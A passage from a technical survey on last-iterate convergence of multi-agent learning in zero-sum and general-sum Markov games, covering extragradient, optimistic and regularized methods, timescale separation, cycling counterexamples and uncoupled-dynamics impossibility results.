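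Let $z = (x,y)$ and $F(z) = (\nabla_x V, -\nabla_y V)$, so that both players move along $-F$. If $V$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, as in every matrix game, then $F$ is monotone, meaning that $\langle F(z)-F(z'),\, z-z'\rangle \ge 0$ for all $z, z'$. Korpelevich proved in 1976 that the extragradient method converges for all monotone problems, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025). Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) that the error of the last iterate after $T$ steps is $O(1/\sqrt{T})$. In a Markov game, $V$ need not be convex in $x$ or concave in $y$, so these theorems do not apply.

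### The Minty condition and a game that violates it

The Minty condition is weaker than monotonicity. It requires a single point $z^\star$ such that

$$\langle F(z),\, z-z^\star\rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z,$$

so that a small joint gradient step from any $z$ never points away from $z^\star$. When Daskalakis and colleagues wrote, this was the only general tool they knew for proving last-iterate convergence without convexity.

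They showed that the condition can fail in a ratio game with two actions per player:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & \delta \\ -\delta & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} s & s \\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Player 1's second action always ends the game, and its first action ends it with probability $s$. If player 1 chooses its first action with probability $a$ and player 2 with probability $b$, then

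$$V = \frac{-ab + \delta(a-b)}{1-(1-s)a},$$

and the only equilibrium is $a = b = 0$. The Minty condition at that point requires $a\,\partial V/\partial a - b\,\partial V/\partial b \ge 0$ for all $a$ and $b$.

When $s = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and both players always choose their first action, the game lasts two rounds on average and player 1 wins a penny in each. The derivative of $V$ is −3.8 with respect to $a$ and −2.2 with respect to $b$, so player 1 has a strong incentive to stay away from its equilibrium policy and player 2 has a weaker one to move towards its own. The Minty expression is $-3.8 + 2.2 = -1.6$, so the condition fails. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it fails whenever $\delta < (1-s)/(2s)$, and they note that no other choice of $z^\star$ works either.

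In their experiments, the extragradient method nevertheless converged from this starting point with a learning rate of 0.01. In a randomly generated game where the condition fails even close to the equilibrium, the method converged more slowly and with oscillations. It also appeared to converge in random games with several states.

A weaker version of the Minty condition lets the inner product be negative, by up to a constant $\rho$ times the squared size of $F$, but the convergence theorems require $\rho$ to be small. In *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022), related methods converged well on a ratio game even though the estimated $\rho$ was more than ten times the problem's estimated Lipschitz constant. However, *Escaping limit cycles* (2023) cites a result of Hsieh and colleagues that extragradient with shrinking steps can converge to a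 cycle in some min-max problems, so a proof for the ratio game has to use that game's particular structure.

### A partial answer for games with one controller

In *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2023), Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues found a structure that covers the two-action example, where only player 1 affects how long play lasts. The expected number of rounds is $1/D$, where $D = 1-(1-s)a$, and player 1's gradient contains this number as a factor. This gradient therefore grows when player 1 prolongs the game, but the benefit of returning to equilibrium does not grow in proportion.

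Multiplying player 1's gradient by $D$ removes this distortion. The Minty expression becomes

$$D\,a\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial a} - b\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial b} = V(a,0) - V(0,b),$$

and the right-hand side is never negative, because $a=0$ and $b=0$ are equilibrium policies. At $a = b = 1$ in the numerical example, the left side is $-1.9 + 2.2 = 0.3$.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that an optimistic gradient method with this correction produces an ε-approximate equilibrium in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. An optimistic step uses the previous gradient to predict the next one. The theorem covers zero-sum Markov games in which one player alone controls the transitions. It assumes exact gradients and guarantees that some iterate, not necessarily the last, is close to equilibrium. The players also no longer follow identical rules, because only the controlling player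 rescales its gradient, which requires it to estimate how often play visits each state.

The correction does not extend directly to ratio games in which both players influence the stopping probability. Player 1's factor would have to be $x^\top S y / x^{\star\top} S y$, which depends on both its unknown equilibrium policy and player 2's current policy. In the single-controller case, the factor does not depend on player 2's policy, and its unknown part is a constant. No published proof or counterexample appears to settle the original question for a constant learning rate.

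### Optimistic steps with a slow critic

Players can also get last-iterate convergence by learning in a separate matrix game at each state instead of following the gradient of $V$ itself. In *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021), the payoffs of these games depend on value estimates for the next states, as in decentralized Q-learning. Each payoff is bilinear in the two policies at that state, so each game on its own is monotone.

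At every state, each player keeps a base policy $\hat x$ and a played policy $x$. If $g$ is its latest gradient, it updates

$$\hat x \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(\hat x - \eta g), \qquad x \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(\hat x - \eta g),$$

where the second update uses the new $\hat x$. In matching pennies, this damps cycling at about the same pace as extragradient, but it needs only one gradient per step. A critic then moves its value estimate for the state a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the way towards the payoff that the current policies achieve. The policy's learning rate $\eta$ stays constant while $\alpha_t$ falls as $1/t$, so the matrix games change more and more slowly.

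Wei and colleagues prove that both players' policies approach the set of equilibria. With exact gradients, the average squared distance to that set falls as $1/T$ after $T$ iterations. The result also covers the ratio game, which can be rewritten as a discounted game with an extra "game over" state. It does not answer the open problem, which concerns extragradient steps on $V$ without a critic.

The constants in the theorem are very large. For five states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the learning rate must be below about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$, and the bound on the squared distance drops below 1 only after roughly $10^{32}$ iterations, ignoring constants the theorem omits. The bound also depends on a number $C$ that relates a policy's duality gap to its distance from equilibrium, and $C$ can be tiny. For example, dividing the stakes in matching pennies by 1,000 also divides $C$ by 1,000.

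Players who do not know the game must estimate their gradients from play. They hold their policies fixed for a batch of rounds, mix in some random actions, and average the results for each action. To reach a squared distance of $\xi$, they need about $1/\xi$ iterations with about $1/\xi^3$ rounds in each. The duality gap is at most proportional to the unsquared distance, so a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds. The players have equal roles, but they must agree on the batch length, which depends on how long play takes to move between states.

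### Entropy regularization from a single stream of play

Regularized GDA uses an entropy bonus to damp cycling, but one player must still learn more slowly than the other. Shicong Cen and colleagues showed in 2021 and 2023 that identical learners can use the same bonus when they know the game, with finite-time convergence guarantees for the last iterate. However, a state's value in the regularized game includes both players' bonuses, so each player has to learn the entropy of its opponent's policy.

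Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) removed this exchange in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. ("Bandit feedback" means that a player sees only the reward of the action it took.) Each player includes the bonus when it updates its policy but not when it updates its value estimates. The estimated loss for an action with probability $p$ contains the extra term $\epsilon_t \ln p$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the weight on entropy. With $\epsilon_t = 0.1$, this term lowers the loss by 0.46 for an action with probability 0.01 but by only 0.07 for an action with probability 0.5, so it pushes the probabilities of rare actions back up.

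In a matrix game, the regularization weight $\epsilon_t$ falls as $t^{-1/8}$ and the learning rate $\eta_t$ as $t^{-5/8}$. At each round, regularization reduces the players' divergence from the regularized equilibrium by a fraction $\eta_t\epsilon_t$, while noise, estimation bias and the movement of that equilibrium increase it. These increases offset the reduction when the divergence is of order $t^{-1/4}$. The duality gap grows with the square root of the divergence, so it falls as $t^{-1/8}$, ignoring logarithms.

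For Markov games, Cai and colleagues apply the same rule at every state and add slowly changing value estimates. The duality gap of the current policies then falls as $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any chosen $\nu > 0$. The bound also contains the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$, where $L$ bounds the expected time to get from any state to any other. This factor is large when $\nu$ is small. With $L = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, it is $10^{12}$.

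The bound on $L$ must hold whatever policies the players use. For games in which players can avoid some states, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker result they call path convergence. The average duality gap at the states visited during play, measured in the matrix games that use the true equilibrium values, falls as $t^{-1/10}$. This rules out endless cycling along the path of play, but it guarantees little about what the players would do in states they rarely reach.

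### Smoothed best responses and function approximation

Players can also damp cycling by moving gradually towards a softmax best response instead of following a gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed this rule in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* for players who see only their own payoffs. In matrix games, players need order $\varepsilon^{-1}$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash distribution, an equilibrium in which both players use softmax responses. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of an actual Nash equilibrium takes order $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples and deliberate exploration. The rate for Markov games is also $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

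In *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen and colleagues extended this approach to games with too many states for a table. Each player estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of features of the state and action. It keeps a fast weight vector $w$, which it updates from rewards, and a slow vector $\theta$, from which it computes its softmax policy. At each step it moves $\theta$ slightly towards $w$:

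$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta(w-\theta).$$

The player also uses frozen copies of both vectors to compute the values of next states, and refreshes the copies only after many steps. With $\beta = 1$ the two vectors are the same, and the method is the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm from single-agent reinforcement learning, apart from details such as the softmax.

Chen and colleagues prove that the last iterate reaches a small duality gap with a polynomial number of samples when the estimate is linear in the features. They assume that, under every pair of policies the players can represent, play keeps visiting all states and distinguishes all the features. The theorem does not cover neural networks, which practical systems use.

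### Faster convergence with a log barrier

Zhang (2026) improved the exponent to 1/4 in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. The table uses Zhang's comparison of the four methods, where $t$ is the number of rounds of play. It ignores logarithms and the size of the game.

| Method | Duality gap | What the bound covers | Assumptions about reaching states |
|---|---|---|---|
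| Wei and colleagues | $t^{-1/8}$ | Final policies of a run of planned length, with high probability | Bounded travel time between all states under any policies; players know a bound |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | $t^{-1/8}$ | Final policies of a run of planned length, in expectation | Bounded travel time, and play must not return to states on a fixed cycle |
| Cai and colleagues | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | Current policies in every round, with high probability | Bounded travel time; players need not know the bound |
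| Zhang | $t^{-1/4}$ | Current policies in every round, with high probability | Bounded travel time; players need not know the bound |

The players need 256 times as many rounds to halve the bound on the duality gap when the exponent is 1/8, more than 512 times as many when it is $1/(9+\nu)$, and 16 times as many when it is 1/4.

In Zhang's algorithm, each player stores a policy, a value estimate $w(s)$ and a running average $z(s)$ for every state. A single temperature $\tau$ controls the strength of the regularization. The player scales values by $1-\gamma$ so that they lie between 0 and 1, and then proceeds as follows:

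1. It divides play into covers. A cover ends once the players have acted in every state at least once. During a cover, the player keeps $w$, $\tau$ and all learning rates fixed.
2. After each round, it computes the target $Y = (1-\gamma)r + \gamma w(s')$ from the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It updates its policy at the state it has just left, with a learning rate $\alpha$. The signal is $Y - w(s)$, divided by the probability of the action it took.
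4. It moves $z(s)$ a fraction $\kappa$ of the way towards $Y$.
5. At the end of the cover, it moves each $w(s)$ towards $z(s)$ by $\beta$ times the difference, but counts no difference as larger than $\tau$. It then lowers $\tau$, more slowly if some $z(s)$ is still far from $w(s)$.

The policy update uses a log barrier, $-\sum_a \log p(a)$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. As a penalty, it draws the policy towards the uniform distribution and damps cycling. It also determines how far each step moves the policy, which matters because dividing by a small probability produces huge gradient estimates. Under the log barrier, an action's new probability is roughly $p/(1+\alpha\ell)$ before renormalization, where the scaled loss $\ell$ lies between −1 and 1. If $p = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and the action does as well as possible, its probability rises to about 0.0105.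 A plain gradient step with the same rate would be an increase of 5.

### Three learning rates inside each player

Zhang's two players use the same set of rates, but the rates within that set differ widely. For a fixed game and a small temperature, they scale as follows.

| What the player updates | Rate | Order in $\tau$ | Order after $t$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average $z$ | $\kappa$ | $\tau^2$ | $t^{-1/2}$ |
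| Policy | $\alpha$ | $\tau^3$ | $t^{-3/4}$ |
| Value estimate $w$ | $\beta$ | $\tau^4$ | $t^{-1}$ |

The average has to change faster than the policies so that $z(s)$ reflects the players' current behavior. The value estimates change most slowly, for the same reason as in decentralized Q-learning. In the method of Cai and colleagues, a single value estimate both averages noisy rewards and defines the matrix games. Updating this estimate slowly stabilizes the policies but also slows the averaging. Zhang's separate running average avoids this conflict.

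The exponent 1/4 follows from the slowest rate. In each cover, $\tau$ falls by a fraction of order $\beta$, which is of order $\tau^4$, so it takes order $\tau^{-4}$ covers to bring the temperature down to $\tau$. The average length of a cover does not grow with time, so $\tau$ falls as $t^{-1/4}$. Zhang shows that the duality gap is at most of order $\tau$ by splitting it into two errors, how far the policies are from solving the current matrix games and how far $w$ is from the values of those games. If a value estimate is far off, each cover moves it $\beta\tau$ towards its target, while the target moves by at most $\gamma\beta\tau$, so the gap between them shrinks by at least $(1-\gamma)\beta\tau$.

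Both players must know the discount factor, the total number of actions and that the game is zero-sum, and they must start from the same values. Since both observe the states and can infer the same reward, they then compute identical values and temperatures without communicating. Decentralized Q-learning requires less shared knowledge, since its players need not know that the game is zero-sum.

The full bound is of order

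$$\frac{A+B}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}}\left(\frac{L+1}{t+1}\right)^{1/4}.$$

With two actions each, $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the duality gap is at most 10, and the bound falls to 1 after about $3 \times 10^{12}$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The dependence on $t$ cannot be improved much. Zhang cites a lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ by Côme Fiegel and colleagues for uncoupled players in matrix games who see only their own payoffs. Faster rates are possible in matrix games if the players also observe each other's actions.

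## Where the proof uses the zero-sum assumption

Daskalakis and colleagues leave cooperative, many-player and other non-zero-sum games to future work and expect extensions to reach only weaker kinds of equilibrium. To see which parts of their proof carry over, suppose player 1, the slow player, minimizes $f_1(x,y)$ and player 2, the fast player, maximizes $f_2(x,y)$. The game is zero-sum if $f_1 = f_2$. If $f_1 = -f_2$, the players share a payoff, because minimizing $f_1$ is the same as maximizing $f_2$.

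### A rate gap across players

| Step of the proof | What it relies on | In general-sum games |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dominance for each player | That player's own objective, with the opponent fixed | Holds |
| The fast player comes close to a best response | $f_2$, and small steps by player 1 | Holds |
| The slow player descends $\Phi$ | Player 2's gain is player 1's loss | Fails |
| A near-stationary point of $\Phi$ is a near-optimal policy | Player 2's best response is player 1's worst case | Fails |

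Gradient dominance does not require the zero-sum assumption, and Giannou and colleagues use it in general-sum games with any number of players. The argument that the fast player keeps up does not require the assumption either, because every line holds with $f_2$ in place of $f$. Player 2 therefore still gives up little of its own reward on average.

Player 1's descent also needs player 1's cost to be close to the worst case whenever player 2 is close to a best response. This holds in a zero-sum game because the reward that player 2 gives up equals the amount by which player 1's cost falls short of the worst case. In other games, a small loss for player 2 can go with a large change for player 1. Suppose each player has a button that lowers the presser's payoff by 0.01 and raises the other player's payoff by 1. Player 2 is always within 0.01 of its best response, but whether it presses changes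 player 1's payoff by 1.

### The missing term

Now let player 2 respond perfectly, with a single best response $y^\star(x)$ that changes smoothly. In the limit of a large rate gap, player 1 follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\nabla_x f_1(x, y^\star(x)).$$

The natural candidate for a quantity that falls along this motion is player 1's cost against a best-responding opponent, $F(x) = f_1(x, y^\star(x))$. By the chain rule,

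$$\nabla F(x) = \nabla_x f_1 + (Dy^\star)^\top \nabla_y f_1,$$

where $Dy^\star$ is the matrix of derivatives of the best response. Player 1 follows only the first term, because its policy gradient treats player 2's policy as fixed. The second term is the effect that player 1 has on its own cost by changing player 2's response.

In a zero-sum game, $y^\star$ maximizes $f_2 = f_1$, so $\nabla_y f_1 = 0$ and the second term vanishes. The zero-sum proof uses Danskin's theorem for this step. The term also vanishes if the players share a payoff, because $y^\star$ then minimizes $f_1$, so again $\nabla_y f_1 = 0$. In both cases, $F$ falls at the rate $\|\nabla_x f_1\|^2$ until player 1 reaches a stationary point. Player 1 descends its worst-case cost, $\max_y f_1$, in the zero-sum case and its best-case cost, $\min_y f_1$, in the shared case. More generally, the term vanishes whenever $f_1$ equals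 a constant times $f_2$ plus a function of $x$ alone.

Without the term, the proof has a gap, but learning can still converge. In the employment game, the employee works with probability $w$. A best-responding employer inspects if $w < 1/2$ and trusts if $w > 1/2$, so the employee's reward is $2w$ below 1/2 and $3-w$ above it. The reward jumps from 1 to 2.5 at $w = 1/2$, and the gradient does not capture this jump. An employee who learns slowly still settles at the equilibrium, $w = 1/2$, because it gains by working more when the employer inspects and by working less when the employer trusts.

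### A game in which the slow player circles forever

The following example is the author's own. It is a continuous game, in which each player picks a point in a disc, and not a Markov game. Player 1 chooses $x$ in a disc of radius 1, player 2 chooses $y$ in a disc of radius 3, and

$$f_1 = \tfrac12\|x\|^2 + x\cdot y, \qquad f_2 = -\tfrac12\|y - Mx\|^2, \qquad M = -2I + J,$$

where $J$ turns a vector by 90 degrees. Player 1's cost is strongly convex in $x$, and player 2's objective is strongly concave in $y$. Player 2's best response is $Mx$, which has length $\sqrt5\,\|x\|$ and so always fits in its disc.

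The only equilibrium is the origin. Player 1's best response to a given $y$ is the point of its disc nearest to $-y$. At an equilibrium, $x$ must therefore be either zero or a positive multiple of $-Mx = 2x - Jx$. Since $Jx$ is perpendicular to $x$, $x$ must be zero.

With a best-responding player 2, player 1's gradient is $x + Mx = -x + Jx$, so the slow motion is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (I - J)x.$$

The component $x$ pushes player 1 outwards, and the component $-Jx$ turns it around the origin. Player 1's distance from the equilibrium grows as $e^t$ until it reaches the edge of the disc. There the projection cancels the outward push, and player 1 circles the edge forever. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a starting distance of 0.01, it reaches the edge after about 4,600 steps and then takes about 6,300 steps per turn.

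The missing term here is $M^\top x$, and $F(x) = -\tfrac32\|x\|^2$. Player 1's cost falls from 0 to −1.5 as player 1 moves out to the edge, then stays constant as player 1 moves along it. No function of $x$ could fall throughout this motion, because player 1 keeps returning to the same points. Player 1's cost is lower on the cycle than at the equilibrium, and player 2's payoff is the same. The cycle is still not an equilibrium, because at every moment player 1 could lower its cost by another $\sqrt5 - 2 \approx 0.24$ if player 2's choice stayed fixed.

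No other ratio of learning rates makes the origin attract play. If complex numbers represent points in the plane, $J$ becomes multiplication by $i$. Small deviations from the origin then grow or shrink at rates $\lambda$ that solve

$$\lambda^2 + (\eta_x+\eta_y)\lambda + \eta_x\eta_y(-1+i) = 0,$$

and one solution has a positive real part for all positive $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$. In a zero-sum game with such strong curvature, gradient descent-ascent converges from nearby at any ratio.

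### Repelling equilibria in linear-quadratic games

Equilibria that repel gradient play also occur in a standard class of control problems. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies players who jointly steer a system with state $z$. The next state is $Az + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2$, where player $i$ chooses the control $u_i = -K_iz$ and learns the matrix $K_i$. Each player has a cost that is quadratic in the state and in that player's own control.

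Although the costs are not convex in the policies, a set of policies in these games is stationary exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, as in Markov games with finitely many states, provided the starting states vary in every direction. Mazumdar and colleagues analyse the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the players' combined gradients, at an equilibrium. Since the players move against their gradients, an eigenvalue with a negative real part marks a direction in which play moves away from the equilibrium. If the eigenvalues have real parts of both signs, the equilibrium is a saddle, and among nearby starting points, gradient play converges to it only from a set with zero volume. Zero-sum linear-quadratic games have no equilibria of this kind.

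To find out how common such equilibria are, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with a two-dimensional state and one control variable per player, so that each player learns two parameters. For each setting of the costs and of player 2's influence on the state, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries uniform between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium for each, and checked its eigenvalues. The share of games with a saddle equilibrium ranged from 0% to 25% across settings.

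| Setting ($b$: player 2's influence on the first state variable; $q$, $r$: its cost weights) | Games with a saddle equilibrium |
|---|---|
| $b = 0$, $q = 0.01$, $r \approx 0.35$ | About 250 of 1,000 |
| $b = 0$, all tested $q$ and $r$ | At least 5% |
| $b$ between −0.5 and 0.5, $q = 0.01$, $r = 0.1$ | None |

The last two rows appear to contradict each other at $b = 0$, $q = 0.01$, $r = 0.1$, which lies in both ranges. The frequencies also depend on the chosen distribution of games, so they are weak evidence of how often policy gradient fails under other distributions.

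In two of the saddle games, Mazumdar and colleagues started both players within 0.25 of the equilibrium and ran policy gradient with a step size of 0.05. Both times, the policies moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a cycle around it. The average policies were not an equilibrium either.

These runs used the same step size for both players. The theorem allows different step sizes, but its proof assumes that a saddle remains a saddle when each player's gradient is multiplied by a different rate. This multiplication preserves the sign of the product of the eigenvalues, and a negative product guarantees a repelling direction. The product is positive in both games with cycles, so a suitable difference in step sizes might stabilize them.

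### A rate gap within each player: the fast estimates

The convergence proof for the decentralized Q-learning of Sayin and colleagues uses the zero-sum assumption both to show that the fast estimates settle in a nearly fixed matrix game at each state and to show that the slow value estimates then converge.

The fast part requires the stage games to become nearly zero-sum, which happens because the rewards cancel. If the rewards do not cancel, $Q_1 + Q_2$ stays large, and the bound on the players' best-response values allows policies far from equilibrium.

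The fast estimates can cycle even in a matrix game. In a 1964 chapter on two-person games, Shapley showed that fictitious play can cycle forever in the following game.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number, and the column player wants to be one column to the left of the row player's number, with column 3 counting as left of column 1. The only equilibrium is for both to mix evenly. Suppose play starts at row 1, column 1. The column player eventually switches to column 3, the row player follows to row 3, and the column player moves on to column 2. Play continues this way through six cells and returns to the start.

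A player switches only when its opponent's new choices outweigh the accumulated old ones, so each run is longer than the last, by about 47% in the limit. Each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the one before, so the frequencies never settle. At one corner of the limiting cycle, the row player has chosen its three rows 13%, 59% and 28% of the time.

Shapley remarked that fictitious play can fail only if a game mixes coordination with competition. This game has both, because the players compete over who wins but share an interest in avoiding the three cells where both get nothing. The cycle never reaches those cells, so the players win a total of 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

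The starting point also matters. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) reports that fictitious play converged about one time in three in a game of this class when players started from random mixed strategies.

Decentralized Q-learning has the same problem in Shapley's game if the temperature $\tau$ is low. Near the even mix, a small deviation in one player's estimates changes the other's estimates by a factor of $1/(3\tau)$, and the two responses together also rotate the deviation by 120 degrees. Each estimate meanwhile decays at rate 1. The deviations therefore grow at rates $\lambda$ with

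$$(\lambda+1)^2 = \frac{e^{\pm 2\pi i/3}}{9\tau^2},$$

and the largest real part is $1/(6\tau) - 1$. The equilibrium repels play when $\tau < 1/6$. In a zero-sum game, the right-hand side is never positive, because the two payoff matrices are $A$ and $-A^\top$. The real part of $\lambda$ is then always −1, so play returns to equilibrium at every temperature.

### A rate gap within each player: the slow values

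The slow part of the proof relies on Shapley's iteration, which needs each matrix game to have a single value. This value is well defined in the zero-sum case because, as Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) state in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, all equilibria of a zero-sum matrix game give the same payoffs, and combining player 1's strategy from one equilibrium with player 2's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium.

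Both facts fail in the cooperative game where (Up, Left) gives both players 2 and (Down, Right) gives both 1. These equilibria have different values, and if one player chooses Up and the other Right, both get 0. The iteration therefore needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium, and no rule makes it a contraction. The contraction that Ozdaglar and colleagues describe depends on the value of a matrix game never changing by more than the largest change in its payoffs. In the button game, replacing a 0.01 reward for pressing with a 0.01 penalty changes no payoff by more than 0.02. But the only equilibrium switches from both players pressing to neither pressing, and each player's payoff drops from 1.01 to 0.

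A Markov version of the button game, constructed here as an illustration, makes Shapley's iteration cycle. In every round, pressing earns the presser 0.1 and the other player 1. The game continues with probability 0.5 if nobody presses, 0.3 if one player does and 0.1 if both do. If both players value continuing at $v$, pressing gains the presser 0.1 and costs it $0.2v$, whatever the other player does. Both therefore press if $v < 0.5$, which gives a new value of $1.1 + 0.1v$. Neither presses if $v > 0.5$, and the new value is $0.5v$. Starting from 0, the iteration produces

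$$0,\; 1.1,\; 0.55,\; 0.275,\; 1.13,\; 0.56,\; 0.28,\; 1.13,\; \dots$$

and repeats these last three values forever. The stationary equilibrium has value 0.5, with each player pressing with probability 5/18, about 0.28.

The slow updates in decentralized Q-learning take small steps, which would keep $v$ near 0.5 in this example because a single number that always moves towards 0.5 cannot cycle. With several states and different values for the two players, the zero-sum proof no longer implies convergence.

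Kearns and colleagues prove that, in a game with a fixed number of rounds, the iteration finds an equilibrium under any rule for choosing among the equilibria of each matrix game. The resulting policies depend on how many rounds remain. In the button example, players press with one round left, wait with two or three left, and press again with four left. For discounted games without a last round, they give an example in which the iteration does not converge.

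Even perfect knowledge of the equilibrium values may not be enough to find the policies. At $v = 0.5$ in the button example, pressing and waiting are equally good whatever the opponent does, so the payoff table does not single out a probability of 0.28. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a stronger result, which Zinkevich and colleagues proved in 2005. Two turn-based games, each with two players and two states, can have identical Q-values but different unique stationary equilibria, so no method that computes stationary policies from Q-values alone can solve both. Decentralized Q-learning computes its policies this way. At a positive temperature, small differences between its estimates can encode the right probabilities, but these differences vanish as the temperature falls to zero.

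With more than two players, a zero-sum game can have all these problems, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who takes no actions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Some structure can restore the contraction. For example, *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) obtains a contracting iteration for games in which one central player interacts separately with each of the others.

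### Different rates for each player in Shapley's game

Giving players different learning rates can also help in games that are not zero-sum. In *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, Leslie and Collins (2003) gave each player quickly updated estimates of its action values and a slower policy that moves towards a softmax best response to those estimates. Each player's policy changes at a different rate, and for any two players the ratio of the slower rate to the faster one goes to zero.

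With two players, the slow player's policy approaches the motion

$$\frac{d\pi_1}{dt} = \beta_1(\beta_2(\pi_1)) - \pi_1,$$

where $\beta_i$ is player $i$'s softmax best response. Leslie and Collins prove convergence for zero-sum games and for games with a shared payoff, and in both cases the missing term explains why. They use the slow player's entropy-adjusted payoff against a best-responding opponent, which can only rise, because changes in the fast player's response have no first-order effect on it.

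In Shapley's game, the missing term doesn't vanish, but the slow player converges anyway. Its policy has two free probabilities, so it moves in a plane. Leslie and Collins show that this motion shrinks every small area at a relative rate of at least 2. A planar motion that shrinks all areas cannot have a closed loop, so the policy must approach the only equilibrium. Near the even mix, the growth rates are $e^{\pm 2\pi i/3}/(9\tau^2) - 1$, whose real part is negative at every temperature. The exponential factor is a 120-degree rotation, which pushes the policy inwards. When both players move at the same speed, the growth rates instead involve the square root of this factor, a 60-degree rotation that pushes outwards.

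The other difficult game is a many-player version of matching pennies. Each player wants to match the next one in line, except the last player, who wants to differ from the first. With three players, play can cycle if they all learn at the same speed. If player 1 is the slowest and favours heads, player 3 learns to favour tails, and then so does player 2. Player 1 then moves back towards an even mix. Leslie and Collins prove that play converges when the players' speeds follow their order in the game, and they note that any other order also works.

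The players need not agree on who updates more slowly. Each can draw an exponent $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1 at random and update its policy at the rate $n^{-\rho}$ in round $n$, provided it learns its action values at a faster rate. Two players then almost surely have different exponents, so the ratio of the slower rate to the faster one goes to zero.

These results apply to repeated matrix games, and the limit is an equilibrium in softmax responses at a fixed temperature. With three or more players, the theorem also requires the faster players to settle on a single response to the slower ones, which can fail even when all players share a payoff. Leslie and Collins found no general theorem for two-player games. In the disc game, a slow player that moves towards its best response instead of following its gradient still leaves the equilibrium and ends up circling the origin at a distance of about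 0.89.

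## Impossibility and hardness results for general-sum games

The cycles described so far arise from particular learning rules in particular games. More general theorems show either that no rule of a given kind converges in every general-sum game, or that finding an equilibrium takes too much computation, whatever rule the players follow. These obstacles are independent of each other. Players may move away from an equilibrium even when it is easy to find, and a rule that always converges may need exponentially many steps.

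### Uncoupled rules and Jordan's game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study uncoupled rules, in which no player's updates depend on the others' payoff functions. In continuous time, such a rule has the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F_i(x;\, u_i),$$

where $x$ lists the current mixed strategies of all players and $u_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff function. The rule has to work for a whole family of games, each with a single Nash equilibrium, and it must meet three conditions:

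- Each $F_i$ is continuously differentiable in $x$.
- Play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point and stays there once it arrives.
- Small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially. In technical terms, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $F$ at the equilibrium has a negative real part.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that, for some games, no uncoupled rule meets these conditions in every nearby game. The theorem does not assume that players try to raise their payoffs. Without the restriction to uncoupled rules, the task would be trivial, since the rule $dx/dt = x^\star - x$ leads straight to the equilibrium $x^\star$. That rule is not uncoupled, because computing $x^\star$ requires every player's payoffs.

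One example is a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ gets $a_i$ for succeeding with its first action, 1 for succeeding with its second, and 0 for failing. In Jordan's game every $a_i$ is 1, and in the only equilibrium each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

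Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses its first action. Player 3 mixes only if its two actions have the same expected payoff, which requires $x_1 = a_3/(1+a_3)$. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own. If $a_3$ rises from 1 to about 1.04, the equilibrium moves from $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.51, 0.5, 0.5)$.

The rule must also come to rest at the new equilibrium, so $F_1 = 0$ at $(0.51, 0.5, 0.5)$. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so $F_1$ is the same function in both and is also zero at this point in Jordan's game. Repeating the argument for other values of $a_3$ shows that $F_1$ stays at zero when $x_1$ alone moves away from 0.5. Its derivative with respect to $x_1$ is therefore zero, and the same holds for the other two players. The diagonal of the Jacobian is then zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero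 and cannot all have negative real parts.

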